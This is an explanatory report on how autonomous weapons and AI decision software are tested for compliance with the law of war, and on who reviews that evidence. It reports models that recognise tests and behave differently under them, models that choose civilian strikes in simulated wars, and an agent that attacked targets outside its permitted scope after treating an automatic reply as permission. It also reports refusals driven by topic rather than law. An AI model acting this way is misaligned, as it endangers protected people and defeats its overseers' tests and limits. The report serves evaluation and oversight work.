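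The department calls cognitive instrumentation an emerging solution and says resources for it are lacking. The instrumentation makes a weapon more expensive and complex, and it can produce more data than testers can handle. It may also fail to make AI components understandable, and the department says testers may then need other tools.

### Measuring what a neural network depends on

A neural network consists mostly of numbers with no obvious meaning, and interpretability research tries to work out what they do. One method uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. To apply it to an image, researchers remove parts of the image in every combination and average how much each part adds to the network's score for the correct answer.

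Suppose a recogniser's score for "ambulance" is 0 when researchers hide both the emblem and the road, 2 when they show only the emblem, 6 when they show only the road, and 10 when they show both. The emblem adds 2 by itself and 4 when the road is visible, which averages 3. The road adds 6 by itself and 8 when the emblem is visible, which averages 7. The recogniser labels the ambulance correctly, but 70 percent of its score comes from the road.

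Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied this method to eight networks trained on the MSTAR images. The ground around the vehicle supplied between 27 and 50 percent of the total contribution. The most accurate network, which an official choosing by accuracy would have picked, was right 98.2 percent of the time but got 50 percent from the ground and 27 percent from the vehicle. Another network was right 97.2 percent of the time and got 27 percent from the ground and 53 percent from the vehicle.

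Li and colleagues also removed one of the misleading cues, the difference in brightness between vehicle and ground, which varied by vehicle type. The networks then relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture.

The percentages depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove, and images with holes in them are unlike those the network was trained on. The percentages also apply to whole regions, so a large share for the vehicle doesn't show whether the network used the red cross or the shape of the hull. Such measurements are probably most useful for deciding which pairs to stage. If the road matters, for example, testers should move the ambulance off it.

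A picture of what a detector has found is weaker evidence. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) gives an example in which a standard object detector marks the red crosses on the tents and lorries of a mobile military hospital. The example shows that software can find the emblem in such a picture, but not that a weapon would hold fire because of it.

### Proving the decision rules

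Engineers can prove how a weapon's decision rules will behave if they keep the rules separate from its neural networks. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends this design, in which a component that works with explicit symbols makes the main decisions. Usually this component is a "belief-desire-intention" agent, though these terms don't imply that it has a mind. Its beliefs are stored statements such as "this is a medical vehicle", its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

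Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain how to check such an agent. Engineers list everything that its sensors could report to it. A program called a model checker then runs the agent through every possible combination of reports and checks whether it ever breaks a stated rule. For the munition, one rule might be

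always: B(protected) → not I(attack)

where B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent can break the rule, the checker produces the sequence of events that led to the violation. As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out, one such checker examines the program that the agent will actually run, so there is no simplified model that might differ from it.

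Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, used this method on an agent for an unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that whenever the agent believes another object is approaching head-on, it also believes that it is steering to the right, as the rules of the air require. When they tried and failed to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, they found that a badly timed message could make it try to move to two places at once, a fault that random testing might easily have missed.

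Proofs can also cover how an agent weighs ethical principles. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that their agent always chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes an agent called ETHAN, which receives plans labelled with the ethical principles they affect. The proof shows that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only if every other option is worse under its ethical policy. It does not check whether the policy or the labels are correct.

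This is better evidence about the decision rules than any number of test flights, because it covers every combination of reports, but it doesn't show whether the reports are true. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit and distinguish an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option from one that chooses it because its beliefs are wrong. They consider it most important to rule out the knowing choice. The distinction would help an investigator find the fault after a strike, but most of the danger to the ambulance comes from wrong beliefs, as it does with Arkin's governor.

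The rules also need to cover uncertainty, because a rule about what the agent believes does not help if the munition has detected half an emblem and formed no belief about it. Engineers could add a belief such as "status uncertain" and prove that the agent never attacks while it holds that belief. Testers would still have to measure whether the recogniser reports uncertainty when it should. In 2013, Fisher and colleagues named uncertainty and probability as the most important subject for future work.

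Like any other verification, a proof can't show that a requirement, such as a rule about surrender, is missing. The U.S. Department of Defense says that formal verification is expensive, becomes difficult for large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. If one neural network turns images directly into attacks, the weapon has no separate rules to check this way.

### Software that recognises a test

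A weapon's planning software might use a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Such models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and others showing that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with publicly available weights, and 24 were better than chance at recognizing tests. Given one transcript from a test and one that was not, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for people.

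They also gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests, 12.2 percent when the introduction said the situation was real, and 13.2 percent when it said a grader would assess the answer. In a separate experiment, one model flatly refused 16.5 percent of requests described as real but only 10.7 percent of the same requests described as hypothetical. It is therefore hard to predict which way a test will mislead. A weapon's software might attack more readily in a simulation because nothing there is real, or less readily because someone is grading it.

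Zhuang and Aranguri examined the reasoning that one model, Qwen3-32B, wrote before answering harmful requests. It refused 34.7 percent of the time when it didn't mention a test, and 79.8 percent when it wrote that someone was testing its safety. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a blatantly dangerous request could prompt both the remark and the refusal. They also chose the 55 requests that drew the most such remarks, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Searching the log for such remarks isn't a reliable safeguard either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things.

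A weapon that respects emblems only in tests could get every paired scene right, because both scenes in a pair may look like a test. Testers need to compare a scene that looks staged with the same scene made to look like a real mission. Suppose the weapon attacks 2 percent of ambulances when its messages carry the test range's call signs and 9 percent when they carry those of a combat unit. The seven-point difference is a warning that the test results will not hold in war.

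Even then, testers have to find out which difference between the scenes mattered. One of Google's Gemma models had seemed able to recognise tests, but when Nayan and colleagues separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance. It had been responding mainly to the layout of benchmark questions. Testers should therefore change the call signs, the message format and the scenery separately. If none of these changes affects the weapon's behaviour, they have ruled out only the cues they tried.

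The same comparison is worth making for a simple target recogniser, because it may have learned to depend on the sand of the test range even though it can't detect that it is being tested.

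## What have tests of machines' legal and ethical judgement found so far?

Few researchers have published results from tests like these. The most direct attempt to build such tests is a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the U.S. military. Other researchers have tested language models on written war scenarios, and British government testers have measured how often AI agents attack computer systems they have no permission to access.

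### DARPA's two scales

In January 2024, DARPA invited proposals under the call *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). It wanted to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to perform in it. The second measurement means little without the first, because a munition that spares an ambulance in a traffic jam at dusk has passed a harder test than one that spares it on an empty road at noon.

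DARPA drew on technology readiness levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how close an invention is to practical use. The teams were to devise similar levels for the Department of Defense's five principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They would break each principle into behaviour that testers can observe, much as in Van de Poel's hierarchy.

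Each team also had to build software that generates test scenes, including the data a weapon's cameras, laser sensors and radar would receive. The teams make the scenes harder by putting civilians next to the target, cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement or adding a deceptive enemy. Testers read the weapon software's intermediate steps through "test ports", so they can examine its reasoning as well as its final decision. The programme pays only for ways of testing weapons and weapon software.

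DARPA set targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score, had to reach 80 percent in the first phase and 95 percent in the second. Repeatability is the share of nearly identical scenes that receive the same score, so a benchmark that gives the same score to 30 of 50 such scenes has a repeatability of 60 percent. It had to reach 68 percent in the first phase and 95 percent in the second.

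A benchmark could meet both targets and still be wrong about the law. If testers counted only agreement between scores, a benchmark that put every munition at level five would be perfectly repeatable. DARPA's formal definition avoids this by counting how often the benchmark returns the *correct* level. But that requires someone to know the correct level, and lawyers disagree even about simpler questions.

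DARPA also accepts that generated data can't fully reproduce what real sensors pick up. Its stated aim is to learn how weapons reason about ethical scenarios, not how well they detect and classify objects. This division is reasonable, but it leaves out errors in perception, which are the greatest risk to the ambulance.

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. It gave only an outline of their approaches, a mix of theoretical frameworks, quantification methods, and work on safety and assurance. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

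The plan was for two phases of twelve months, the second of them optional. If the teams started when DARPA announced the contracts and continued without a break, they would finish around December 2026. DARPA promised that the work would be public, but its programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, gives aims and no results, and there seem to be no public ASIMOV scores for any weapon. (Google DeepMind uses the same name for a separate set of robot-safety tests, which *ARC* (2026) describes.)

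### Turning behaviour into a readiness score

One published benchmark probably came out of the programme. Some of the benchmark's developers work at Kitware, and it uses the programme's five principles, readiness levels and test ports. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated quadcopter that searches an area and reports what it finds, such as a mobile radar, but doesn't attack anything.

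The researchers divided the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 measurements. A language model turns a written description into a scene, and other software varies the weather, GPS signal and number of bystanders to produce up to tens of thousands of versions. Each measurement has a difficulty between 0 and 100. In their vehicle-recognition example, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in half of the camera frames.

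A scene is rated only as difficult as its *easiest* factor. A scene at noon in the thickest fog therefore rates only 10, because noon is the easiest hour. This stops a drone from earning a high score for a scene that was hard in only one respect, but it also makes a failure in thick fog look like a failure at an easy task.

When the measurements are combined, failing one can raise the drone's score. The score for a group of measurements is the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share that it passed. In one worked example, the drone passes measurements with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest one, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67 percent.

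Diller and colleagues point this out, and they report both numbers so that the failure stays visible. That works if officials read both. If the easiest measurement were holding fire on a clearly marked ambulance in good light, a munition that failed it would get the higher readiness score, and an official who compared only the scores would choose that munition. It would be safer to name some measurements that a weapon must pass before it gets any score.

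In the vehicle example, the benchmark's rating of ethical difficulty also reflects how hard it is to see. The developers can separate errors of vision from errors of reasoning by replacing the drone's vision with perfect information from the simulator. If the drone still makes the wrong decision, the fault is in its reasoning.

Any method that combines many measurements must give each one a weight. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon could derive the weights itself by running scenarios that vary in proportionality and in protection for its own side. These weights would depend on which scenarios the weapon ran, so testers would need to check the scenarios as carefully as its decisions.

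### Choosing targets in simulated wars

Language models are easier to test than weapons because anyone can give them a written scenario. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three models play out an air war. Each game had six unnamed countries, all controlled by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 games, ten in each of three regions.

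| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% interval for civilian strikes | 2.03–4.91 | 0.41–2.59 | 0.11–1.69 |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models chose civilian targets, although the list clearly identified what each target was and no sensor error was involved. The region made no clear difference to the number of civilian strikes, but the choice of model did, at least between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

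The models in the table struck civilian targets far less often than chance would produce. A game allows up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so a player that picked at random would make about 42 civilian strikes and 42 dual-use strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 made only about a twelfth as many civilian strikes, though it made two-fifths as many dual-use strikes. The label "civilian hospital" evidently affected what the models did. They had something like a disposition to avoid civilian targets, but LLaMA-3.1 still struck at least one in two-thirds of its games.

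In games with any civilian strikes, every model averaged about five. The models therefore differed much more in how many games had civilian strikes than in how many strikes those games had. Gemini-2.5 had only five such games, so the similar averages may be due to chance. Retaliation could also explain them, since every country reads a summary of what the others have just done. Retaliation would not excuse a soldier, because Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on civilians in reprisal.

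The strikes also became more harmful as the games went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike an expected death toll based on past conflicts, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after four turns would have missed the increase.

Drinkall warns that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and offers the numbers as a comparison between models rather than a forecast. No human officers played the same game, so nobody knows how many strikes on civilian targets they would have chosen. The game also sets each target's legal status by its name. A commercial airport can be a lawful target if the enemy flies fighters from it, but the models had no way to find out whether this was happening. All three companies have since released newer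 models.

### Legal judgement in 136 battles

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer than Drinkall's, on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In each scenario, the model acted as a commander and wrote a plan. Three language models then marked the plan by majority vote, using checklists that legal experts had drawn up from the law. The compliance score measures how often a model's plan respected the law when the law constrained the decision.

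| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused | Legal constraints mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% |
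| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

The last three, small models that run on a laptop, often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. The leading models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. Across all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 percent.

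The gap between 92 and 31 percent is too large to be explained by marking errors, but the gap between 92.0 and 88.5 percent may be due to them. On 27 scenarios that human experts had also marked, the three judges using the checklists agreed with the experts 93 percent of the time (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) and 85 percent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2). Each judge therefore made marking errors about as often as the best model broke the law, or more often. Voting should remove some of these errors, but not those the judges share. The judges were also among the models tested, and they ranked first, second and fourth.

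Across the nine models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, refusals and compliance tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.7 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't support their conclusion that the two are "completely decoupled". The larger models do more of both, so the correlation doesn't show that refusing makes a model more lawful. The results better support a narrower claim, that refusals seem to depend more on the topic than on the law. All three of the closed commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. A tester therefore shouldn't count these refusals as abstention.

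The paper also attributes most violations to a failure to notice the legal constraint, because models that mentioned more constraints also complied more. This is weak evidence, since the nine models differ in size, maker and training. A better test would check whether a single model complies more often in the scenarios where it mentions the rule. An experiment with five of the models does fit the paper's explanation. When they reasoned at length before answering, their compliance rose by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, and they were more likely to raise legal points before settling on a plan.

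For weapons, the small models may matter most. A munition that has lost its radio link can't consult a data centre, so any language model it used would have to fit on board. Engineers often shrink a model further by storing its numbers less precisely. When the researchers did this to the three small models, cutting each number from 16 bits to 4, compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. The models' tactical plans also got worse, so muddled answers, rather than a weaker tendency to follow the law, may explain some of the fall. A commander would have learned little about the compressed model from a test of the full one. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide, while the researchers considered five seconds a realistic limit in combat.

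The researchers also removed or falsified parts of the scenarios. The best model's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 percent of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when other reports contradicted 40 percent of it. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the rest. They didn't reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification, as abstention would require. This part of the study scored tactics, not legality, so it doesn't show how many more civilians the plans would have harmed.

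### Staying within permitted targets

A model that writes a lawful plan may still act outside its orders when it has the means to act. The nearest evidence comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the permitted scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to the news site Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

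AISI obtained these figures after switching off the filters that normally block such activity. It also thinks the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks on outside targets, but only occasionally. The 29.2 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model broke a clearly worded limit.

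GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A test that scored only whether a weapon refers doubtful cases to a person would have given the model credit for asking, so testers also need to check what a weapon does when the answer is vague or nobody is there.

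The older models may have completed attacks less often partly because they lacked the skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out a range of other unsanctioned activities more often. The later test included a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but measured only whether it could break in.

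Earlier in 2026, AISI reviewed 122 runs outside simulation, in which agents had access to the real internet. It found a total of 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in ten runs. These were one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible cause. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 3 percent, with an upper bound of 13 percent, which is compatible with the 6.3 percent from the simulation. The tasks were too different for a closer comparison.

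In *WARBENCH*, the more capable models complied with the law more often, but in AISI's simulations, the most capable of the three models went out of bounds most often. These results don't conflict, because *WARBENCH* measures whether a model can apply a rule when it writes a plan, while AISI's simulations measure whether it keeps to a limit while it pursues a goal. For a weapon whose software plans its own mission, a good result on the first test would be a poor substitute for a good result on the second.

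### From text to a weapon

A written scenario gives the model facts that a weapon would have to discover. If the text mentions a hospital, a good answer shows that the model can use that fact, but not that it could recognise a hospital from the air through smoke. A bad answer is more informative, because a model that recommends bombing a building labelled as a hospital is unlikely to do better with a blurred image of one.

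The language models also only gave advice or moved pieces in a game. A commander can reject a model's bad advice before it harms anyone, but a munition that fires by itself has no such check. Its target recogniser is usually a much simpler program than a language model. It might hold fire whenever it detects a red cross, even though it couldn't process a *WARBENCH* scenario. A language model's score, whether high or low, therefore can't replace a test of that recogniser.

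None of these studies tested a real weapon on real vehicles. Shaya's radar networks processed images of real vehicles but did not choose whether to attack them. No published field trial seems to report how often an autonomous weapon attacked ambulances, surrendering soldiers or other protected targets, along with the number of encounters and the conditions. Armed forces may well have run such trials and kept the results secret. They have one good reason to do so, because an enemy who knew a munition's faults could exploit them. That reason applies much more to detailed failures than to overall error rates or the number of trials.

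## Who examines the evidence before a weapon is fielded?

Armed forces keep most of their test results secret, so hardly anyone outside government can check whether a munition avoids hitting ambulances. The state's own lawyers, testers and senior officials have to do it. They can send a weapon back for more tests, restrict its use or reject it, but only if they see the right evidence and have the authority and staff to act on it.

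### What the lawyer has to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review. Each state conducts its own review, no international body checks the result, and the treaty doesn't require the state to publish it. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only a small minority have publicly described a standing review procedure, including Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The United States never joined, but it has reviewed new weapons since the 1970s.

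For most weapons, the lawyer reviews the object itself. To review a new rifle bullet, she can read the design, see what the bullet does to a block of gelatine, and decide whether it breaks the old ban on bullets that expand in the body. She doesn't have to ask whether soldiers will fire it at ambulances, because the soldiers make that choice. With an autonomous munition flying over a road, part of that choice is built into the weapon. If its recogniser can't tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, even a careful commander may be unable to use it lawfully there, and the review may be the only time a lawyer examines the recogniser.

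The lawyers Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders want reviewers to consider the rules on targeting as well as the rules on weapons whenever a machine takes over a task that the targeting rules govern. Australia treats the review as one safeguard among several. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it described a "system of control" that starts with design and testing, continues through training and orders, and ends with an assessment after use.

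The lawyer can't find out how a trained recogniser behaves by reading its design, so she depends on test data and on testers who can explain it. Suppose their report says that the munition spared all 299 ambulances it met. She needs to ask how many different ambulances there were, whether any carried a red crescent instead of a red cross, and what the munition did when mud covered the emblem. If the tests didn't cover these cases, reading the report more closely won't help. She should be involved when the engineers write the requirements, while she can still ask for a missing test.

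The words "some or all circumstances" allow her to find the munition lawful over open country but unlawful over a road that medical vehicles use. This restriction protects people only if the commander's orders and the software settings include it.

Article 36 also doesn't set a standard that a weapon must meet to pass review. A weapon that attacks every vehicle it detects is plainly indiscriminate over a public road, but the treaty doesn't specify whether one that attacks 1 percent of ambulances is too. Two competent reviewers in different countries could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and because neither has to publish their findings, the disagreement might go unnoticed.

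### Senior approval in the United States

In the United States, senior officials as well as lawyers decide whether to field an autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, three of these officials must generally approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must be satisfied that tests have shown the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that a final legal review is complete.

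A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles doesn't need this approval, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons. The munition over the road would need it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The lawyer's review then matters more, even though testers have had the least time to produce evidence for it.

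The directive sets no maximum error rate for ambulances or anything else, and the officials can judge only what the testers decided to measure.

### Test data that the developer never sees

Those testers have had detailed instructions since December 2024, when the Pentagon issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its most useful rule governs who may see which data.

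The manual divides data into four sets. Developers teach the software with training data and adjust it with validation data. They share a third set, the test data, with the testers, so that both sides measure the trained software in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three, represent real operations, and include conditions that differ from those in training.

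The secrecy matters because a developer who can try many versions on the same test may find one that passes by luck. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a recogniser, each of which would attack 4 percent of ambulances, and tries them all on the same 50 ambulances. Each version has a 13 percent chance of making no mistakes (0.96⁵⁰). If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 94 percent. The developer could honestly submit that version as the best of the 20, though it is no better than the rest. Testing it on a large enough set of new ambulances would probably reveal its errors.

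The secret set becomes less useful with use, because when testers explain a failure so that engineers can repair it, they also reveal something about the scenes. The manual calls for adding scenes over time, which should help if the new ones are really different from the old.

Developers, by contrast, are to give testers their training data, the trained models and the settings used to train them. The manual tells testers to help write contracts that secure this access, since a manufacturer might otherwise refuse. A tester who saw that every ambulance in the training images was white could then stage a test with a green one.

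The Department of Defense also tells testers to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit on different hardware. This is sensible because small language models did badly on legal questions after compression in *WARBENCH*. Testers must also record when and how often the software is retrained, because training twice on the same data can produce different models.

### Five principles and no measure for distinction

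The manual requires testers to evaluate a system against the department's five ethical principles, which DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to turn into readiness levels. The glossary defines "equitable" as fair and unbiased. "Governable" means that a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can switch it off when it misbehaves. Both a strike on an ambulance and a crash into a tree would be unintended consequences. None of the five is the legal principle of distinction, and all of them apply to a supply-ordering program as well as to a munition.

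The test plan also has to include measures of the model's performance, and the manual names accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. For a munition, precision is the share of its attacks that hit a lawful target, and recall is the share of lawful targets that it attacks. These are good measures, but an attack on an ambulance counts the same in them as an attack on any other wrong target.

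Suppose a second munition attacks as many enemy vehicles as the one with the looser threshold in the earlier invented test of 1,000 vehicles. It also makes 20 wrong attacks, all on ambulances.

| Measure | First munition | Second munition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Precision | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Ambulances attacked | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | 15 of 750 (2%) | 0 of 750 |

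The two weapons are identical on every measure the manual names, yet one is four times as dangerous to ambulances. The manual requires the plan to explain how testers will derive further measures for the particular system and mission, so a good test team could add an error rate for each kind of protected object, but a hurried team could leave these rates out and still comply. A line making them compulsory for any weapon that selects its own targets would be easy to add and would probably do more for distinction than the five principles do.

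The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department intends to extend it to these when test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers a munition whose only AI is a recogniser trained on labelled images, but not mission-planning software that was trained with rewards for successful strikes or built on a large language model. These are the kinds of software that may abandon restraint when it would mean losing a target, or behave differently when they detect a test.

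The department is being honest in not issuing procedures it doesn't have. The general rules for operational testing and the directive on autonomy presumably still apply to such weapons. But an official who reads that a weapon has "passed operational testing" should ask which procedures the testers used for the parts this manual leaves out.

### Advice that testers may ignore

The U.S. Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing covers a wider range of AI, including software that follows complex rules and software that learns. By its own description it is "not a directive", so nobody is required to use any measure it might recommend for distinction. It lists ethics as one of 13 specific challenges for testers, alongside data, safety and components whose workings nobody can inspect.

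The guidebook reports that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or impossible to test. Testers who receive a requirement such as "the system shall respect the law of war" have to send it back, because more testing can't fix it.

One method is task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks rather than for everything at once. Air forces similarly qualify pilots on one aircraft and mission at a time. A munition might first qualify to attack tanks with gun turrets in open country. It would qualify to attack armoured vehicles on a shared road only after passing tests that include ambulances. This fits the law well, since a weapons review also has to consider the circumstances of use. However, it is hard to decide where one task ends and another begins. A programme manager might treat a road beside a field hospital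 as part of the shared-road task, and a lawyer might disagree.

### The British directive

The British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive applies across British defence, to both weapons and office software. It builds on five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The parts of the ministry that use AI must name senior officers responsible for it, so there should be someone to ask when a project has skipped an ethical assessment.

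The British list of principles includes people's understanding of a system. The nearest American principle, traceability, covers both whether the relevant staff understand the technology and how well engineers document it. Neither list specifies how many ambulances a test should use. JSP 936 could hardly set such a number because it covers all defence AI, so it leaves the choice to each project. Military lawyers at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre still carry out the legal examination of a new weapon as a separate process.

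Britain and the United States organise the evidence differently. Britain has for decades required makers of dangerous military equipment to present a safety case, a written argument that the equipment is safe for a stated use. American testers have more often worked through a list of requirements and given a verdict on each.

### Who the testers answer to

Good rules don't help much if the people applying them depend on the people they check. A programme manager has to deliver a weapon on time, while a tester may have to report that it isn't ready. The United States separates the two roles by giving operational tests to agencies outside the programme. In 1983 Congress also created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee the most important tests and report on them to the defense secretary and to Congress. This office wrote Manual 5000.101.

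The testers are not fully separate from the programme. Under the manual, the programme manager provides the infrastructure for testing AI and, together with the testers, appoints the "trusted agent" who helps maintain the secret test data. Both arrangements are practical, since the programme has the money and the engineers. They also give a manager who is behind schedule some influence over what the testers can do.

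In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. His argument has some merit, because the armed services' own test agencies conduct the trials, and a second set of reviewers takes time.

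But those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons. An office outside the services is useful because it can tell the defense secretary things a service would prefer not to. The cut also came less than six months after the manual added to testers' duties, which now include building secret data sets, judging whether these resemble real operations, and including AI specialists in their planning. The order doesn't show that any particular test got worse, but with half the staff, the office has to examine fewer weapons or examine each of them less closely. Autonomous weapons need more scrutiny than conventional ones.

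According to the guidebook, published four months after the order, autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. This correctly describes who can prevent an accident, but the commander's legal duties have not changed. She now depends even more on a smaller number of people she has never met.

### An assurance case for the munition

By the end of testing, the officials may have thousands of pages of trial records, proofs, simulations and expert opinions. An assurance case organizes this evidence into a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The author divides one main claim into smaller claims that together support it, and attaches evidence to each. A useful case also states what would prove each claim wrong, which engineers call a defeater.

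For the loitering munition, the main claim might be:

*On dry nights, over the marked 20 kilometres of road, this version of the munition attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of the armoured ambulances it meets.*

The claim specifies the weather, place, software version and kind of error, so a reader can see when it doesn't apply. Six smaller claims could support it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
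|---|---|---|
| The tests included every type of ambulance that uses the road | A list from intelligence staff and medical organisations | A relief agency has brought in a new model |
| The munition spares these ambulances in ordinary conditions | 299 random encounters, drawn from secret test data, without an attack | The encounters used only ten different vehicles |
| It spares them because of the emblem | Pairs of scenes that differ only in the emblem | Every vehicle in the pairs was white |
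| It holds fire when it can't see enough | Trials with more and more mud over the emblem | It also holds fire when the mud is somewhere harmless |
| It stays over the marked road | A proof of the boundary software, and flights with jammed navigation | The enemy sends false satellite signals instead of jamming them |
| Tonight's conditions match the claim | A weather report and a check of the software version | Rain arrives after launch |

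The last column lists the reviewer's questions. If she learns that the testers used only ten ambulances, she can see that the second claim fails, because repeat flights over the same vehicle may add little evidence, and that the main claim, which depends on it, fails too. She doesn't have to reject the whole file, and the programme can then run more trials or make a weaker claim.

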